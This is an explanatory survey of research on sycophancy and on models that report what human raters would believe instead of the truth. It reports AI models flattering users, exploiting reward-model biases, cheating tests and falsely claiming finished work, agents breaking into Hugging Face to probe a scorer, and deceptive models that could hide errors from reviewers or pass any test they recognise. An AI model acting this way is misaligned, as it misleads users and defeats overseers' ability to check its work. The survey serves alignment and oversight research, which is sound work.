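On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

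The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The same kind of approval also misled OpenAI's review. Users in a small trial appeared to like the new model, and most automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive results.

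This is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about what the model learned. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its account of the causes an early assessment. The model was flattering the same users who rated it, so a general habit of agreeing would have earned thumbs-ups without the model having to predict what each user believed.

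### Learning the grader's weaknesses

Anthropic's 2025 study on auditing language models for hidden objectives used a model trained on documents describing biases in reward models. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that were described in the documents but left out of the later training. If the model had learned only separate habits, training it to exploit some biases shouldn't have made it exploit others.

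The model had apparently learned a more general aim of giving answers that a reward model would score highly. This is closer to a learned model of the rater than anything in the sycophancy tests. But the model had learned what the grader liked from documents, whereas an ordinary chat model would have to infer this from its rewards. The study shows that a model can apply knowledge of a grader to new cases, but it doesn't show that standard training usually teaches models to do this.

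In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

### User profiles in 2026

To measure sycophancy in more recent models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users and recorded whether agreeing with each one would be appropriate. They tested 14 models, the newest of which included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had no other information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%.

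Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase depended on the match between the person and the message.

Each message already contained the user's claim, so the models could identify the user's view without the profile. The profile may have led the models to predict that the user would welcome agreement. It may also have made the claim more believable, since some claims were about personal experiences that nobody else could check.

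The models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. A model that only copied stated claims should not treat these users differently. But the messages also differed in wording, and a model might treat an insistent claim as better evidence than a tentative one. The profile and the signs of openness are better evidence than the 2023 tests that a model represents the user, but neither shows what the model expects a rater to believe.

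### Sycophancy before preference training

If sycophancy comes from raters' preferences, it should appear or grow when developers train models on those preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy of the model after each training stage. The table gives average scores across the families. Instruction finetuning trains a model to imitate example replies.

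| Test | After pretraining | After instruction finetuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validating or protecting the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model family, the largest rise in siding with users' opinions came later, during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, so raters' preferences can't have directly caused it.

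Imitation of polite text plausibly explains much of the pattern. To examine this, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations associated with sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. Pretraining text scored lowest. The highest-scoring datasets in every model family came from instruction finetuning, and their examples tended to be subjective, with many positive words such as "pleased" and "glad". So the models may have learned to be agreeable more from example replies that developers selected than from people's writing in general.

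Raters could still have influenced these examples indirectly, because models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of them. These were frontier models, and a small model could pick up habits from them that once earned approval without training on human preferences itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. They also found that, in all three families, the replies raters preferred activated the sycophancy direction more than the replies raters rejected.

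Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results in Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy then increased. They point out that training with a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it. Preference training can therefore be partly responsible for sycophancy that was present before it began.

Yao and colleagues help explain why studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy. They tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found that two behaviors begin at different stages. Models that had only been pretrained already moved towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user merely objected to an answer they had given, these models mostly kept it. After further training, every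 model gave in to objections more often.

This differs from the first row of the table, where pretrained models gave way most often. In that test, the user's later objections included reasons and citations, and pretrained models often produced malformed responses that the researchers had to filter out. Yao and colleagues avoided some of these problems by reading the probability of each answer directly. They also cite a 2026 study that found the tendency to give way to objections grows mainly during preference training, so the origin of this behavior isn't settled.

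### When deference is reasonable

A user's opinion is often evidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a question with two possible answers, and users who disagree are right 80% of the time. The odds in favor of the model's answer become

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.58,

which is a probability of about 37%, so the model should change its answer. If it had been 99% sure, the probability would still be about 96%, and it should keep its answer. Deference is therefore reasonable only when the model is sufficiently uncertain and the user sufficiently reliable.

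The share of answers that a model changes can't distinguish reasonable deference from sycophancy, because it depends both on how strongly the user influences the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. For a model's own answer a and a suggested answer x, they define

gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

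The model switches to the suggested answer x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose the push is 1.5, in natural logarithms. A model that gave its own answer 60% and x 20% had a gap of 1.1, so it switches. A model that gave them 90% and 5% had a gap of 2.9, so it keeps its answer even though the push was the same. Further training tends to make models more confident in their answers, so they may switch less often without having become less deferential.

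Models' preference for professors over unreliable sources looks like reasonable use of evidence, but their tendency to give in to users looks less reasonable. When the user objected and named another answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance rather than a response to evidence. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Atwell and colleagues, which used a Bayesian analysis to argue that rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy.

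A model can give in to a user's objection without predicting a rater. It may have learned from example conversations that the assistant apologizes after an objection, perhaps because the user was right in most of those conversations.

### Whether the right answer is still there

A model that has learned what raters believe would be more worrying if it also represented the truth and replaced it with the rater's answer. The poems offer some behavioral evidence of this, because the assistants could name the right poet when the user hadn't named a wrong one. But a model may retrieve a fact when asked for it and fail to retrieve it when asked about something else.

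Evidence from inside models is mixed. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Joswin and colleagues, which found that the correct answer was harder to read from the model's hidden layers when a wrong claim came from a more authoritative source. Deference may therefore change the computation that leads to the answer, not only the final choice of words. But supervised probes still found the right answer in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice's opinions. In both studies, the claim or opinion appeared in the prompt.

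These results don't settle what happens when a chat model flatters a user. The probes would need to distinguish the right answer, the user's stated view, and what a rater would accept, all on the same item. If the user and the rater hold the same false belief, a probe can't show whose belief the model represents.

### Separating the explanations

The simplest way to rule out that a model is agreeing with a user's stated view is to leave that view out of the prompt. If the prompt also contains no clues about the user and the model still gives a false answer that raters commonly believe, it can't be copying the user. But it may have learned the answer from pretraining data, where the same misconception is common. To tell whether the answer came from the raters, researchers would have to change what the raters believe and see whether the model's answers change too.

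Researchers could take two copies of the same model from before preference training and train each on the preferences of a different group of raters. One group believes in many herbal cures, and the other doesn't but shares a different set of misconceptions. The training comparisons cover only some of each group's false beliefs, and the test questions cover the rest without mentioning anyone's opinion.

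| Explanation | False answers to the test questions | Giving way to users who object |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of polite text | the same for both copies | likely, even on firmly held answers |
| Reasonable deference | the same for both copies, since nobody states a view | mostly when the model is unsure |
| Learned model of the raters | each copy gives its own group's false answers | depends on what the raters rewarded |

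If the copy trained by believers in herbal cures endorsed cures that never came up in training, it would have learned more than a habit of agreeing with its raters. But it might have concluded that herbal cures work, rather than that its raters think so. Researchers could check this by describing a different evaluator in the prompt. The new description should change the answers of a model that predicts its evaluator, but not those of a model that has adopted the belief itself. In Harris and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the model agreed with wrong answers more often as the described evaluator became more suggestible, though they had trained it to use those descriptions.

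## Superhuman models that report what humans would believe

Researchers can tell that raters are wrong about herbal cures because clinical trials show which ones work. If a model knows more than anyone who could check its answers, there may be nobody to supply the truth. Christiano and colleagues and Burns and colleagues both worry that such a model, trained on human judgments, would report what people would believe instead of what it knows. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

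1. Developers train the model on human judgments.
2. The model can predict those judgments well, even on new questions.
3. On some questions, people are predictably wrong.
4. On those questions, training does not favor the true answer over the one people would give.
5. Therefore, the model's answers to those questions will match human error.

The premises show only that the model's answers may match human errors. If the training data includes questions that people get wrong, the wrong labels favor the human answer. Otherwise, the model's answer depends on its inductive bias. The conclusion also applies only to questions that people predictably get wrong, so a model could fail in this way and still be right about everything people can judge.

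### Where human judgment supplies the training signal

Developers also train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. On these tasks, predicting human opinion brings no direct advantage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp, while working out what a research paper implies is fuzzy. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The argument therefore concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

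Some researchers hope that a model trained on enough checkable tasks will also do well on tasks that nobody can check. Models already write well, for example, although good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reply that people can judge writing reliably, so ordinary human feedback is enough to explain this success. On a task that nobody can judge, developers couldn't measure whether the skill had carried over. That is a good reason not to count on it, but it isn't evidence that the skill wouldn't carry over.

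### How well the model predicts people

Burns and colleagues use the term imitation saliency for the concern that future models will imitate people much more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated small models. A superhuman model pretrained to predict what people write would probably have a detailed, easily accessible representation of human opinion.

Inverse scaling, the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, is therefore weak evidence about human supervisors. Larger students understood the tasks better, but more pretraining on human text, which would teach them about human mistakes, wouldn't necessarily have taught them much about a small model's mistakes.

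The truth may also be less accessible than it was in the experiments, because nobody has written down what only a superhuman model has worked out. On questions where the model's knowledge most exceeds people's, it could learn human opinion much more easily than the truth.

A reviewer's verdict may be easy to predict even on work unlike anything people have seen. No pretraining text records how engineers reacted to a million lines of code by a superhuman model. But if a flaw is too subtle for any reviewer to find, the reviewers will say that the code is fine, so the model only has to estimate how subtle the flaw is. A model would predict reviewers less accurately when they would reach an unusual conclusion of their own, and imitation would then have a smaller advantage in the loss.

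### Which human errors are predictable

Human error is partly noise, which training tends to average out, so the argument depends on errors that most judges share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists thought light waves needed. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. A model trained on physicists' judgments in 1880 would have learned to say that the aether exists, and asking more physicists would not have corrected the error.

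Sometimes people's concept is itself mistaken, which makes it less clear what a true answer would be. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that knows viruses cause the flu, answering people who think it comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests at a party catch the flu, the model can reasonably say that miasma was present, since people use the word for whatever makes illness spread this way. If someone poisoned the guests, the same answer would be plainly wrong.

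Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain errors like the one about the poisoning, where anyone who knew the facts would call the answer false. This makes the argument narrower but stronger, because it requires only that people sometimes miss facts they would understand, and doesn't depend on difficult questions about what people's words mean.

### Whether training favors the truth anyway

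Optimists can reply that truth is a more natural concept for a capable model than what humans would believe. Burns and colleagues assume that a superhuman pretrained model will have some concept, such as honesty, that extends to cases people can't follow in the way they would endorse if they could. They also assume that developers will be able to elicit this concept because it will be natural enough to the model. They mention Wentworth's related hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which are easier to elicit. Truth is plausibly such a concept, since facts about the world help a model predict many things, while a false belief mainly helps it predict the people who hold it.

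However, Burns and colleagues list this as an assumption that needs testing, and human opinion could be just as natural a concept. The optimistic case depends on truth being easier to elicit than human opinion on questions where people are wrong, but the existing experiments mostly tested models on questions people can answer.

Christiano and colleagues observe that people who expect things to go well usually hold one of two views. Some think honest answers will be easy to get, even from extremely capable models. Others think developers can manage with weaker models, whose work people can break into parts they understand, and that these models will help find a lasting solution. People with the second view can accept the whole argument about superhuman models. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that there is a method that works even in the worst case.

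### Mistakes that look right to the people checking

A hypothetical example shows why this failure is hard to detect. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 90 contain errors that reviewers would catch and 10 contain errors they would miss. The reviewers measure an error rate of 9%, while the true rate is 10%. If training on their verdicts corrects all 90 visible errors, the measured rate falls to zero and the true rate to 1%. This is a real improvement, although the reviewers can't detect the errors that remain. If training instead corrects 60 of the visible errors and teaches the model to hide the other 30 from the reviewers, the measured rate is still zero, but the true rate is 4%.

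Wen and colleagues saw approval rise in this way with almost no gain in accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to concentrate the errors in AI-written research among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that models may make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. These mistakes can be just as hard to spot, but in making them the model isn't reporting what people already believe.

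Researchers can measure false claims of success when they know a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the models' developers for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. If a task might have a solution but nobody can recognize one, researchers can't count the false claims.

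People can also check many answers later. If a model predicts that a bridge will hold, the bridge will hold or fall regardless of what anyone believed, and developers can train on the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has often corrected its errors in this way, more reliably in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. They worry most about people mistakenly judging a new AI system to be safe, because they might discover the mistake only after deploying it. Later checking also fails if the evidence of the outcome is false, as with the SmartVault's camera.

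### Mathematics beyond what referees can check

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. According to *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (Hindustan Times), Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person would immediately win a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honors, for the result related to the Riemann hypothesis. But *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (Channel 24, 2026) reports that errors had already led to the withdrawal or correction of some papers. One mathematician tried to read the paper on a problem that had long interested him and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee.

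OpenAI later claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026). OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct, decides what to do with it.

These cases show AI systems producing work faster than experts can judge it, but not that the systems had learned what mathematicians would believe. However, if developers used a committee's approval as the reward, a false proof that convinced the committee would score as well as a valid one.

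Formal proofs can be graded without relying on human judgment. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks that every step follows logically. If training rewards only proofs that pass this check, an invalid proof earns nothing, even if every expert finds it convincing. The argument that a model may learn to report what humans would believe therefore doesn't apply to such tasks.

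People still have to confirm that the Lean code means what they think it means. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, both as a written proof and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) shows that the two proofs don't correspond. Finding the mismatch took two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, Hindustan Times reports. The mismatch is therefore not evidence that the result is false, but the Lean check supports only the formal proof. Anyone who trusts the written proof because of that check is also trusting an AI's translation.

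Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Experts may still be able to confirm that one particular theorem means what it should. A theorem's statement can be far shorter than its proof, so checking the statement is much easier than reading 1,147 pages. A more serious limit is that most fuzzy questions have no formal version. Nobody can write a theorem about whether the diamond is still in the vault without first assuming a great deal about the vault and its sensors.

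### Choosing plans by the answers they produce

A wrong answer can do much more harm when a search uses it to choose a plan. When the SmartVault's planner searches for actions that produce footage people would approve of, tampering with the camera may even score higher than defending the diamond, because a real defense can visibly fail.

Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans fakes the footage perfectly and scores higher than any honest plan. The planner draws plans at random and picks the highest-scoring one.

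| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is a fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The developers now add a reporter and discard any plan if the reporter answers that the diamond will be gone. A search through 100,000 plans will come across about ten fakes. If the reporter tracks the truth but misses a random 1% of thefts, at least one fake gets through in about 10% of searches. A human simulator lets every fake through, because a person watching the footage would see a diamond. It could answer correctly for 99.99% of all plans and still fail on almost every plan the search selects.

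More cameras would make faking harder. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fake the readings from all of them, and developers would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

Developers could also search less for plans that the model rates highly. Burns and colleagues describe two ways to use knowledge elicited from a superhuman model. Ideally, it would be reliable enough to serve as a reward that other models can safely optimize. Otherwise, people could use the model as an oracle and ask it individual questions. They leave open how well answers learned from weak labels would hold up under optimization. Using the model as an oracle would put much less optimization pressure on its answers, but some would remain because people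 would still tend to carry out the plans that got reassuring answers.

### Prediction and deliberate deception

A human simulator needs no goal beyond accurate prediction. It says a stolen diamond is safe because a person would think so, whether or not anyone gains from the theft. A deceptively aligned model, by contrast, behaves well in training because that serves goals of its own, which it then pursues when deployed.

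Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written safety research could be convincing and badly wrong even if no model had a hidden objective. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, so they won't start out deceptive. Human simulation would be possible even if that assumption were correct.

Both kinds of model could give the same false answer about a theft, so researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart.

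| | Human simulator | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Why it gives a false answer | people would believe it | the answer serves the model's goals |
| Harmless questions that people get wrong | repeats the human mistake | usually gains nothing by answering falsely |
| Training with true labels on questions people get wrong | raises its loss, so training pushes the model away from simulation | may change little, since the model can give the right answers during training |

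These differences are suggestive but not conclusive. A deceptive model might repeat common misconceptions to avoid detection. It would also need a good model of human beliefs to lie convincingly, so finding one in its activations wouldn't rule out deception.

Human simulation and deception also call for different remedies. Better labels and better-informed supervisors can reduce human simulation, but a deceptive model can pass any test it recognizes as a test. Developers would have to prevent the hidden goal from forming or detect it without relying on the model's behavior in training. Christiano and colleagues see some overlap, because both problems require a way to favor an honest model over another with the same training loss. They also suggest extracting the knowledge a deceptive agent would have had, without training that agent.

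### Better-informed overseers

Supervisors who know more will be wrong on fewer questions. Christiano and colleagues ask how far this can go. They begin with a human operator who runs the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator provides the label, a reporter that predicts what the observer believes gets it wrong. But a reporter could also pass training by simulating a more thorough person who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

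AI assistants could run experiments and teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest, but suggest that training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. A developer with a limited budget could therefore end up with a model that knows more than its assistants can teach anyone. The reporter could then simulate a person who has learned as much as those assistants can teach.

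A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. It aims to use no more computing power than training the original model takes. People could then give labels based on everything the model had learned. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing they would recognize as a diamond, in which case they couldn't use it to say where the diamond is.

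Even if none of these methods guarantees that a model will report the truth, each reduces the number of human mistakes a simulator would repeat. That may be enough when the model is only slightly more capable than its supervisors.

UK AISI also lists debate as a way to help human judges, who decide between two models arguing opposite sides. A debater could win by exploiting a mistake that judges reliably make. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate in which, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, one of them can win only with an argument that holds even if a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. If the argument rests on 1,000 answers and ε is 1%, it must hold even if ten are wrong. A commenter asked how researchers could choose ε, since they can't measure how often people are wrong on questions with no known answers.

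Judges also have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if the papers are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, don't handle shared uncertainty well, so people could judge every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

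Simple oversight methods seemed to work in some earlier experiments, but those results may not last. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed such experiments in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, an advantage that probably contributed to the good results and that shrinks as models become more capable.
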